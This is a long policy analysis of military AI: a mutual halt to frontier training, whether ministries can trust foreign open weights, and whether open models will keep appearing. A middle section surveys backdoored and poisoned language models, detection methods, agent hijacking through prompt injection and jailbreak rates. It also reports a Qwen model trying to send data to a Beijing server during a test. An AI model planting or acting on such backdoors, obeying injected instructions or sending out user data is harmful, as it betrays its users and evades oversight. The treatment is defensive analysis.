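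By the same reasoning, AI has plateaus for some tasks, such as translation, but no general plateau. It is still some way from a plateau in planning, judging by Scale AI's test of mission analysis, and there may be none in attacks on defended networks while both sides keep getting better models.

A mutual halt could create a plateau there, because neither attackers nor defenders would get a new base model. Unlike the nuclear plateau, this one would depend on a political agreement and would end when the agreement did.

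States with nuclear weapons may also be able to rely on the older plateau. A nuclear power that fell well behind in AI could still threaten nuclear retaliation, so its survival would not depend on having the better model. This would no longer hold if AI helped a rival find its missile submarines, disable the networks that carry launch orders or shoot down enough of its missiles. The PLA has asked for systems to detect American submarines, but there is little public evidence that a better language model would help much with this. For the nuclear powers, k is probably lower than talk of a race implies. A state with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally cannot rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation.

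### Decision superiority and adoption

Pentagon officials usually express relative advantage as "decision superiority", which means making better decisions faster than the enemy. When the department announced its May 2026 agreements with AI companies, Emil Michael said the aim was "absolute decision superiority", according to To Vima. Superiority is measured against an adversary, so this is a claim about relative advantage.

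The evidence in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* is about how staff use AI. In five months, they set up hundreds of thousands of agents on the GenAI.mil platform, and the department claims that many tasks now take days instead of months. If that is even partly true, the gain is large, and it came from giving ordinary staff models that anyone outside the department could already use. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai likewise think the important change in American military AI is that models, cloud computing and operational data are coming together on classified networks after years of separate projects.

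The speed of a decision depends on much more than the model. Suppose a headquarters takes twelve hours to turn a new intelligence report into orders, and the model's work takes one of those hours. Doubling the model's speed would save half an hour, much less than dropping an approval that takes three hours. A frontier model's advantage would have to come mostly from better advice, which officers would need to recognise as better and act on in time.

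Research on earlier technologies supports this emphasis. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that whether a military benefits from an innovation depends on how much the innovation costs and how far the organisation must change to use it. Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies did more to work out how to fight with large numbers of carriers. Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about economic power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and standard parts through more of its industries, with the help of many ordinary engineers, and became the leading economy.

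This research is evidence that the state with the best model does not always win, but it is weaker evidence that a state can safely stop training. Ding's cases concern productivity and unfolded over decades, while a cyber operation can succeed or fail within hours. The countries that adopted new technology well could also buy or copy what others had invented, as a state can when its rivals publish their models. If rivals keep a much better model closed and adopt it just as well, good organisation will not make up the whole difference.

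Under a mutual halt, though, adoption would become the main way to compete. All sides could keep connecting models to their data, training officers to use them and cutting delays. A state 5 points behind on Epoch's index might well have the more useful military AI because more of its staff could use it.

### The objection that a frozen gap favours the leader

A halt would preserve the leader's advantage. China, for instance, might object to signing an agreement that keeps its models permanently behind America's.

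Lieshout, criticizing Grieco, points out that a state should compare a deal with what will happen if it refuses. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its partner gains far more from it. In the same way, a follower should compare the gap that a halt to training would freeze with the gap it expects if training goes on. It should compare the frozen gap with equality only if it expects further training to let it catch up.

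The fearful ministry, with s at 0.1 and k at 0.9, shows how much this expectation matters. If it signs, it stays at 155 against 160. Its alternatives after two more years of training look like this:

| What the ministry expects if training continues | Own model | Rival's model | Effect of signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It falls nine months behind | 179 | 190 | gains about 3 |
| It stays four months behind | 185 | 190 | loses 3 |
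| It draws level | 190 | 190 | loses 8 |
| It leads by 10 points | 200 | 190 | loses 18 |

With a limit of 10, the follower should sign in every case but the last. A follower that expects American export controls to hold it back should freeze the gap early. But if American officials also expect the gap to grow, they will be inclined to wait, and the two sides may be ready to sign only when they disagree about who is winning or fear something worse than losing.

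In 1972, the United States signed its first strategic arms agreement with the Soviet Union even though the agreement set a lower ceiling for American missile launchers than for Soviet ones. Kissinger was defending those ceilings in his outburst about superiority. The Americans could accept fewer launchers partly because, as Krepon notes, their missiles, submarines and bombers were better. A state behind in AI could likewise accept weaker models if it had compensating strengths, such as more drones or better use of its models.

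The objection still has some force. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models states whose arms influence how they settle disputes, even when nobody attacks. A leader with a frozen advantage might get its way more often over trade or territory, year after year. In Fearon's model, states can limit their military competition only as far as the risk of war allows, so a follower that found the results intolerable might build up other weapons or leave the agreement.

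The gap is also much harder to accept if a capability threshold falls within it. A five-point gap may mean that the follower's staff papers are slightly worse, or that only the leader can break into a hardened network. In the second case, a mutual halt would preserve the advantage the follower most fears. Negotiators could let the follower train up to the leader's level but not beyond it. A leading ministry with k at 0.9 would then lose another 4.5 units because its 5-point lead would be gone. With s at 0.1, its total loss would be 7.5, still within the limit of 10.

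## Whether a military can trust weights trained abroad

The strongest downloadable models are Chinese, so an American or European ministry that avoids them must use a weaker model. Most other countries have no strong model of their own, so a ministry there that wants one must either train it or rely on weights produced abroad.

Officials have three worries about weights trained abroad. Someone may have planted a backdoor during training. The model may give slanted answers, or refuse to answer, on subjects that its developer's government finds sensitive. It may also be easy for an attacker to trick. Arguments about Chinese models often treat these as one problem, although the evidence for each is very different. A backdoor could do the most harm, but nobody has publicly shown a malicious one in a major released model. Slanted answers and vulnerability to attack are well documented, and a ministry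 can measure both.

### Why the weights do not reveal what a model will do

An engineer with the source code of an ordinary program can search it for a line that changes the program's behaviour on a certain date. A language model has no such line, because a single learned rule may involve many of its weights. Engineers can run the model on any input and record its activations (the intermediate values it computes), but nobody can yet look at the weights and list everything the model will do.

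Testers can't try every possible input. Gaperon-8B, a research model, was deliberately trained with a harmless trigger, a string of nine Latin tokens that makes it switch from English to French. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^45 strings of that length, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would never guess it.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the trigger's signal passes through the middle of Gaperon's network separately from the model's normal representation of language. Simple classifiers that read the activations keep labelling the text as English until late in the process, so a defence that looked for signs of French in the middle of the network would miss the switch.

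A trigger can also be ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to behave helpfully under evaluation and harmfully when, for example, the prompt gave a specific year. A model like this passes standard safety tests. A ministry would have particular reason to fear a trigger that appears only in wartime, because peacetime use would never set it off.

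### How few poisoned documents it takes

Someone who wants to plant a backdoor does not need to control the training run. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from AISI, Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, tested how many poisoned documents an outsider would have to get into the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

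Researchers measured the effect of poisoned training documents by the perplexity of the model's output, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of more than 50 means the output has visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for models of every size tested, while 100 documents had no reliable effect. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but corrupting them took no more poisoned documents. For the largest models, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or one in 620,000. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

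Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an eight-billion-weight Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, needed ten examples to make an open-weight model write code that attackers could exploit, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. It took her about an hour and cost less than $100.

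The gibberish result may not hold for subtler behaviour. A backdoor that slightly worsened a model's targeting advice might need many more poisoned documents, and Souly and colleagues did not test any model with hundreds of billions of weights. The small number of documents needed also matters little if the suspected attacker is the developer, who controls all the training data.

Outsiders could also poison a model, because developers everywhere train on text from the public web. A French or Korean model could therefore contain a backdoor its own developer knew nothing about. Training at home removes the risk that a foreign developer plants a backdoor, but not the risk that a foreign intelligence service does so by editing websites. Paxton-Fear's experiment points to another risk, that somebody tampers with a model after its release. A ministry can largely avoid this by downloading the weights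 from the developer and checking the file's digital fingerprint, though it must still vet the data its own contractors use for fine-tuning.

### Looking for a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Backdoor detection has improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews a method that tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, then ranks possible triggers. The method flagged 36 of 41 models whose backdoor always produced the same output, and none of 13 clean models. It was less reliable on six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, where the output varies, though it found a working trigger in most of them. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

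Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 10% chance that a foreign model has a backdoor. The method missed 5 of 41 backdoors, or 12%. If it never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.3% (0.1 × 0.12 divided by 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9). But a state that expected such a test would design its backdoor to pass. If the method missed 80% of such backdoors, a clean result would lower the chance only to about 8%.

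Another method gives investigators a hint about the trigger's subject. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied it to a model with a trigger based on the word "deployment". The method ranked a group of prompts about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. For a model whose trigger came from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character. Investigators could then search for triggers related to those subjects. A meaningless trigger would probably leave fewer clues.

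A ministry could also watch for a backdoor taking effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes controlled experiments in which classifiers that read a model's activations scored above 99% at separating harmful episodes from normal ones, where guessing would score 50%. Open weights have an advantage here, because customers of a closed service cannot see the activations. But researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, by known methods, and a hostile developer's backdoor might look quite different.

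### Whether anyone has found one in a released model

There is no public proof of a malicious backdoor in a major open-weight model. American officials fear that Chinese models contain backdoors that steal users' information, but nobody has produced solid evidence of one, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. Researchers deliberately planted the backdoors in Gaperon and the other research models, and disclosed them.

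This is only modest reassurance. An intelligence service that found a backdoor might keep quiet about it, and few public tests have looked for one. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for capability, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, but its report describes no search for backdoors. CAISI and AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber capabilities.

On 26 October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian competitor of Alibaba, reported that Alibaba's released model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send data to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing during a security test, according to Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model ruled out external tools in its written reasoning, but then tried to upload a short test string. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet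 connection.

Cohere saw Alibaba's Qwen model try to send data to a Beijing server in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. At that rate, a service that performed 10 million actions a week could still make up to 100 attempts a week. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, quotes Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst as saying that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting".

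Outside researchers suspected that the behaviour was an accident of training. Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of simulated tasks, and if many of them stored files on Alibaba's servers, the model could have learned to do the same, as The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* explains. Critics also objected that Cohere, while investigating the cause, had typed the start of a network command and let the model complete it. Cohere replied that the model had made the original attempt without this help, and it published the logs. One sceptic who read them accepted that Qwen invents suspicious web addresses but found no confirmation of a backdoor, according to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*.

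An accident seems more likely than spying, because a spy would gain nothing from a placeholder string. But a model's accidental file uploads could harm a ministry as much as deliberate ones, though an air-gapped network would stop both.

### Slanted answers and worse code

Political slant is easier to demonstrate. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. It later tested Kimi K2 Thinking in several languages and found that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so a ministry that tested only in English would miss most of the slant.

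CAISI is not neutral. President Trump's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented its DeepSeek results as proof that American AI dominates. But CAISI also reported that Kimi was relatively uncensored in English, which did not help Lutnick's case.

The slant can affect work that has nothing to do with politics. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks, combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, and ran each combination five times. With no description, 19% of the programs had security flaws, close to the 16% that Lawfare gives for a Western open model. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

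CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%. Each description produced 250 programs, of which about 48 were flawed in one case and 68 in the other. Chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly 3% of the time, so a few such differences would appear among 121 descriptions even if politics had no effect. CrowdStrike does not say whether it corrected for this. It also used a language model to find the flaws, and that model agreed with a human expert on 91% of a sample of 85. Still, chance would not easily explain why mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong all made the code significantly worse.

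CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. It thinks it more likely that training the model to follow the party line also taught it to associate these names with something bad, which then affected its code. As with a backdoor, an irrelevant phrase changes the model's behaviour, but this effect could have arisen without anyone intending it. A ministry should therefore test a model with the names and places that will appear in its real work.

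Evidence conflicts on whether slant passes from one model to another. CrowdStrike found that a smaller Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs often showed even stronger biases than R1. But Semafor reports that a model the American company CTGT trained on outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, which the original had denied. The results may differ because the companies used different kinds of outputs, since training on answers about finance or mathematics gives a model little exposure to political views.

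A model's political slant is a serious problem for an analyst who asks it about Taiwan, but hardly matters to a mechanic who wants part of a manual translated.

### Ordinary weakness to attack

Even a model with no hidden behaviour can be easy to fool. In agent hijacking, as CAISI explains, an attacker puts instructions in an email, website or document that the agent will read, hoping it will obey them instead of its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

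CAISI tested the downloaded weights on its own machines rather than through DeepSeek's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. A ministry that ran the same weights would therefore have the same problem.

With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals), the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This should worry a ministry less, because its users are its own staff and armed forces often complain that models refuse too much.

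These are weaknesses of particular models, not necessarily of all models trained in China. CAISI later tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking longer than other open models but not as long as closed American ones.

Whichever country the weights come from, publishing them helps an attacker. An enemy who knows which model a ministry uses can download it and test attacks on it in private until one works. Fine-tuning makes the ministry's copy somewhat different, but an attack that works on the original may well work on the fine-tuned copy too.

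### What isolation, further training and testing can remove

| Worry | Isolation | Further training | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Stops the model sending data out, but not giving bad advice or writing flawed code | May weaken or remove it, with no guarantee | Finds some backdoors but cannot rule out the rest |
| Slanted answers | No effect | Corrects much of the slant on subjects the engineers know about | Finds slant readily, if testers use the right languages and subjects |
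| Weakness to hijacking | Keeps out live web pages, but not a trap in a captured or intercepted document | Can make the model more resistant | Measures resistance to known attacks |

An air-gapped network is the most dependable protection, because it works even if nobody understands the model. But it protects only against leaks. A planner inside the network could still act on advice that a backdoor had altered.

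Evidence is mixed on whether further training removes backdoors. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training the model on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, but that a specialised method improved removal even when engineers did not know the trigger.

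Military fine-tuning is a poor substitute for that specialised training. EdgeRunner's engineers had to change the weights in very small steps to preserve the model's abilities, and steps that small would probably preserve a backdoor too.

A ministry can reduce the remaining risk by limiting what the model may do, requiring a person to approve important actions, and giving the same question to models from different countries. Two developers are unlikely to have planted the same trigger, although poisoned web pages could affect both models. These precautions are probably good enough for translation and drafting. Even a small chance of a backdoor may be too much for target selection or control of weapons, and no current test can prove that a model doesn't have one.

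### Governments that restrict foreign models

Some governments have decided not to take the risk. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that on 24 July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' tools built on its models. The Navy, the Commerce Department and the states of New York, Tennessee and Virginia had already restricted DeepSeek.

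DHS's strongest reasons for its order apply to DeepSeek's apps and online service, which send users' prompts to servers in China. A local copy of the model does not send prompts there. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware, but the research it cited was about flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The order is therefore weak evidence that the weights are dangerous.

The order also does not settle what American forces may use, because it excludes purchases by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Civilian agencies can ask for an exception if removal would harm an essential function, and the secretary must review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*. Cohere, which would benefit from tighter rules, has asked governments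 to clarify whether their restrictions cover Chinese models that run on government computers.

### Domestic models and their foreign foundations

In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the forces and several public research bodies access to models from the French company Mistral, run on French infrastructure. France gives up some capability by choosing a domestic supplier, because Mistral's open models score well below the strongest Chinese ones.

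In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to train models from scratch, aiming for 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, one of the country's best-known technology companies, because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The programme is mainly civilian, but it shows how strictly a government can define a domestic model.

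Other national models would fail that test. Rakuten AI 3.0, which received Japanese government funding and was the country's largest model when it launched in March 2026, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Another government-funded Japanese model, from the company Abeja, is built on Qwen, as is Singapore's Sea-Lion. Such models may serve local languages well, but they inherit whatever the Chinese developers put into the weights. If an American civilian agency bought a product based on Rakuten's model, the DHS order would probably require the agency to remove it.

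China wants independence too, which is one reason the PLA moved from Llama to Chinese models. If every state that distrusts foreign weights insisted on training its own frontier models, no agreement to restrain frontier training would be possible.

### Whether distrust requires frontier training

A military that distrusts a foreign model is worried about who trained it and on what data. A weaker domestic model addresses this worry as well as a stronger one, so the demand for domestic models does not in itself require frontier training.

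Developers could train a large model under a cap of 10^25 operations. Assuming the usual six operations per weight per token and the 20 tokens per weight that Souly and colleagues used, a run of that size could train a model with about 290 billion weights on 5.8 trillion tokens. That is over 20 times as many weights as their largest model had. Kimi K2.5, a near-frontier model, was trained with fewer operations than the cap.

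A cap on capability could be a bigger obstacle. A strict agreement might forbid South Korea's 95% target because it is so close to the frontier. The French arrangement would be easier to accommodate, since Mistral's models are already well behind the frontier. Negotiators could set the limit some distance below the best existing model and let every state train up to it.

For tasks that need a stronger model than its domestic one, a ministry could run the best foreign weights on an isolated network and have the domestic model check their output for suspicious code or advice. The weaker model would miss some subtle sabotage, but an attacker would have to get past it as well as tamper with the foreign weights.

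A halt to frontier training would also make foreign weights easier to trust. Testers now have a few months with each leading model before a better one replaces it. If the best models stayed the same for years, researchers in many countries could examine the same few files and share what they found. That would make a backdoor harder to hide, although states would also have longer to look for weaknesses to exploit.

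### Joint training under inspection

States that cannot afford their own models, or do not trust one another's, could train one together. The arrangement might work like this:

1. The participants agree on the code and the data, and each searches the data for poison.
2. They fix the dataset and record its digital fingerprint, so that nobody can change it unnoticed.
3. During the run, the operators save the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the training on their own machines and compare the results.
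4. Each state takes a copy of the finished weights and fine-tunes it in private on its own classified data.

Inspectors from rival states would have a strong incentive to search thoroughly. If the checks worked, they would show that the weights came from the agreed data and code, which no developer of a leading open model now lets outsiders verify. The checks would not prove that the data was clean, because 250 poisoned documents would make up only about one token in 14 million in a dataset of 5.8 trillion tokens.

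The inspection would add less work than it seems, because a restraint agreement already needs inspectors to check that large runs stay below the cap. But the United States and China probably wouldn't use a joint model for their most sensitive work, since each would know exactly which weights the other had started from. Joint training is more plausible for a group of European or Asian states that trust one another reasonably well and mainly want to avoid depending on either country.

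## Whether new open-weight models will keep coming

Even a ministry that fully trusts foreign weights needs developers to keep training new models and releasing the weights. Developers can stop whenever they like, and whether they continue will depend on what they gain from it and what their governments allow.

### Why developers give models away

A company may give away one costly product to sell more of another, which Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls commoditising a complement. Nvidia is the clearest example. Hindustan Times' editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia's chips sell better when there are many small developers than when there are a handful of closed laboratories. The editorial also notes that Meta undercut its closed rivals with its Llama models without hurting its own advertising business.

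Meta has since become more cautious. It keeps its strongest model, Muse Spark, closed and publishes a smaller one, Muse Glimmer. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment that a recent Meta model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". OpenAI's open gpt-oss models are much weaker than the models it sells, so it probably loses few customers by releasing them. Mistral appeals to European governments largely because they can run its models themselves, and Consensus Drift counts six national projects that build on them, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones.

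The strongest open models come from Chinese laboratories, which have more reasons to publish. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) traces several of these reasons to a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. If a Chinese laboratory publishes its weights, developers worldwide improve the model on their own machines. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their hardware to run it, which matters because, by Liang's account, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

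Trust is another reason to release weights. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said that American customers "just don't accept your API", meaning online access to a model on a Chinese company's servers, but they will accept weights they can run themselves. Z.ai had kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and changed its mind after DeepSeek became famous with R1.

The Chinese government gains influence when other countries adopt Chinese open-weight models. President Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI in a speech on 17 July 2026, and the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* interprets the speech as making openness state policy. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) describes the strategy as giving the weights away, selling the products around them and benefiting from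 the resulting dependency. Cheung and Wang add that the PLA needs the weights to run models offline and fine-tune them on classified data. But a Chinese company could give the PLA its weights without publishing them, so this need better explains why Beijing wants domestic models than why it lets foreigners download them.

Much open-weight publishing is a follower's strategy. A laboratory that is behind gives up little revenue by publishing its weights and gains users it could not otherwise reach. If it took the lead, customers would pay for access, and publishing would sacrifice more revenue. Some Chinese companies already think this way. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and in January Alibaba's managers, who wanted revenue from paid access, disagreed with technical staff who wanted to publish everything.

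### Beijing's draft export controls

In July 2026 China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring publication, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the proposal as a possible turn away from Beijing's long support for open weights, which would affect states that want AI sovereignty.

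According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a frontier model would need a licence if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least two trillion weights, or placed in the world's top ten on some public ranking. No released Chinese model had reached the training threshold by 20 October, when the largest had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations. Four, including Kimi K3, had crossed the weight threshold. The ranking test is so vague that it could cover almost any successful model, because the rankings may measure usage, safety or training efficiency as well as ability.

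| What would go abroad | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights already in the public domain | No control |
| Use of a restricted model through a website or app | No control |
| Weights of a new frontier model | Licence, with a promise of automatic approval for open-source releases |
| AI that is very good at writing malicious code and evading defences | Prohibited |
| A model trained on "core data", whose leak could gravely harm the state | Prohibited |

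This would suit foreign businesses better than foreign armed forces, because a business can use a Chinese model through a website, but a ministry with an air-gapped network needs the weights.

Much depends on what automatic approval means. The state newspaper Global Times promises "immediate approval upon filing" in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026). Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether it will amount to extra paperwork or a new way to control open-source AI. In late November, the law firm Akin found that officials had not released all the details, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal.

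Interim rules have required companies to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 4 November. So the rules have not stopped the release that matters most to foreign users.

The proposed export ban may have changed what developers release. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Moonshot reduced its model's offensive cyber abilities and that Tencent did the same with Hy4. Alibaba, which had promised in July to publish Qwen3.8-Max, unveiled the latest edition of its flagship series without weights, though it might have withheld them for the revenue even if no ban had been proposed. For a defence ministry, the loss of cyber ability may be worse than a delay, since cyber work is where having a weaker model is the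 greatest disadvantage. Fine-tuning might restore the ability if the developer had only trained the model to refuse, but this would be much harder if the developer had left the relevant material out of training.

Chinese scholars have proposed going further. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested to a roundtable at the Supreme People's Court that companies should only have to register basic open models, but should submit frontier models to export controls and a security review, and in principle never publish models that bear on national security. Beijing could enforce this. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* reasons that because the government can stop any release, it must have considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. The reason a senior Z.ai engineer gave Cheung and Wang is that few people have the computers to do much harm with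 such large models, and that the United States, which has the computers, also has better models. That argument became harder to defend in October, when CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

### The debate in Washington

American officials have considered restricting Chinese open models, partly in retaliation for distillation, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* in Tech Policy Press. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". CNAS (2026), in an August article for Just Security, adds that Chinese models have weak safeguards, that the Chinese military uses them, and that they are displacing American open developers.

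The US government has limited power over weights that are already public. Its January 2025 rule on AI exports would have required licences for advanced closed weights but exempted published ones, and the government withdrew the rule before it took effect. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoint for weights is before publication, when the US government has authority over American developers but not over Moonshot. A US ban on Chinese models would bind American users and might remove files from Hugging Face, but other countries would keep their copies.

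Restrictions on American releases are therefore the larger threat to allied ministries that avoid Chinese weights. Senate negotiators want Washington to have the power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, has argued that open weights undermine investment in the frontier. Truth on the Market replies that he cannot claim both that the frontier is valuable and that free substitutes will destroy the incentive to reach it. But both claims could be true, because customers may value a better model highly and still pay for it for only four months, until a free one catches up.

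*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper by safety researchers, proposes that developers decide how openly to release each model based on rigorous testing of its risks. Like Chen's scheme, this would leave plenty of open models for translation and drafting but withhold those best at attacking networks.

### Support for open releases

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others answered with a public letter on 24 July 2026. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that open weights protect customers from dependence on one provider, but concedes that they carry "real and distinct risks" once they leave the developer's control. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* counts two dozen signatories, while Hindustan Times counts nearly 150. The difference is probably due to others signing later. Three days after the letter, more than 30 companies formed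 the Open Secure AI Alliance to defend continued access to open models (Kelley (2026), in *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*).

The signatories include OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed. They asked the government not to restrict publication, which does not commit them to publishing.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced in Congress in early September, has a similar limitation. It would promote American open models and require regular public warnings about the risks of models from foreign adversaries, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper critical of the bill. This might raise demand, but a ministry's problem is supply. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, comes closer to what a ministry needs. It notes that American open releases are voluntary one-offs, so nobody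 can plan around them. It proposes exempting laboratories from some antitrust rules if they publish capable models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the risks.

Earlier predictions that the supply of open models would dwindle have not held up well. Withers (2024) suggested in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that rising costs and secrecy might make open models fall further behind. By Raschka's count, however, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by slightly less at its release in 2026 than Llama 3.1 405B had in 2024. American pressure has probably helped sustain the supply. After the Commerce Department cut off foreign users' access to Claude in June, a Japanese laboratory advertised its model as free of "the risk of export controls", and even the American contractor Palantir recommended open weights to customers abroad, according to Lawfare.

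New open models will probably keep appearing for at least the next year or so. They are much less certain to stay close to the frontier, because in late 2026 that depends on one company, Moonshot. If Beijing had refused to license any model above two trillion weights, the best open score on Artificial Analysis' general index in November would have been 33 instead of 46. Without any Chinese models, it would have been 31.

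### If releases stop while closed training goes on

If developers stopped publishing models altogether, a ministry's adapted models would fall further behind every year. A partial stop is more likely. Developers might publish only smaller models, or hold back their best ones for a year. A constant one-year delay would leave a gap of about 15 points on Epoch AI's index, compared with 5 to 8 now. Translators and clerks would hardly notice, but in the year before each release, network defenders would face attacks that use better models than any they could download.

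The ministry could still narrow the gap somewhat by using better adaptation methods, or by training its own model on the outputs of closed ones (distillation), as Chinese military researchers do. But distillation requires access to the closed model, which its developer can refuse, and a rival can apply the same adaptation methods to a stronger base model.

### If an agreement stops all frontier training

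In this scenario, the public models the ministry uses get older, but so do everyone else's. No rival gets a better base model, so the ministry falls behind only if others maintain their models better.

Model weights do not wear out, so a ministry can keep copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro indefinitely, along with the software that runs it and the ministry's own training data and test results. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* points to an advantage of a fixed model, since users do not have to repeat their tests each time a supplier issues an update. Old models also stay useful for simple tasks, as the PLA unit's use of GPT-3.5 suggests.

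There is little direct evidence on how a fixed model ages over many years, but its knowledge of events will certainly go out of date. Retrieval deals with most of this, but it works less well when an analyst does not know what to ask for. An analyst who asks which enemy units could cross a river may get an answer that ignores bridging equipment introduced since the model was trained, because nothing in the question led the search program to it.

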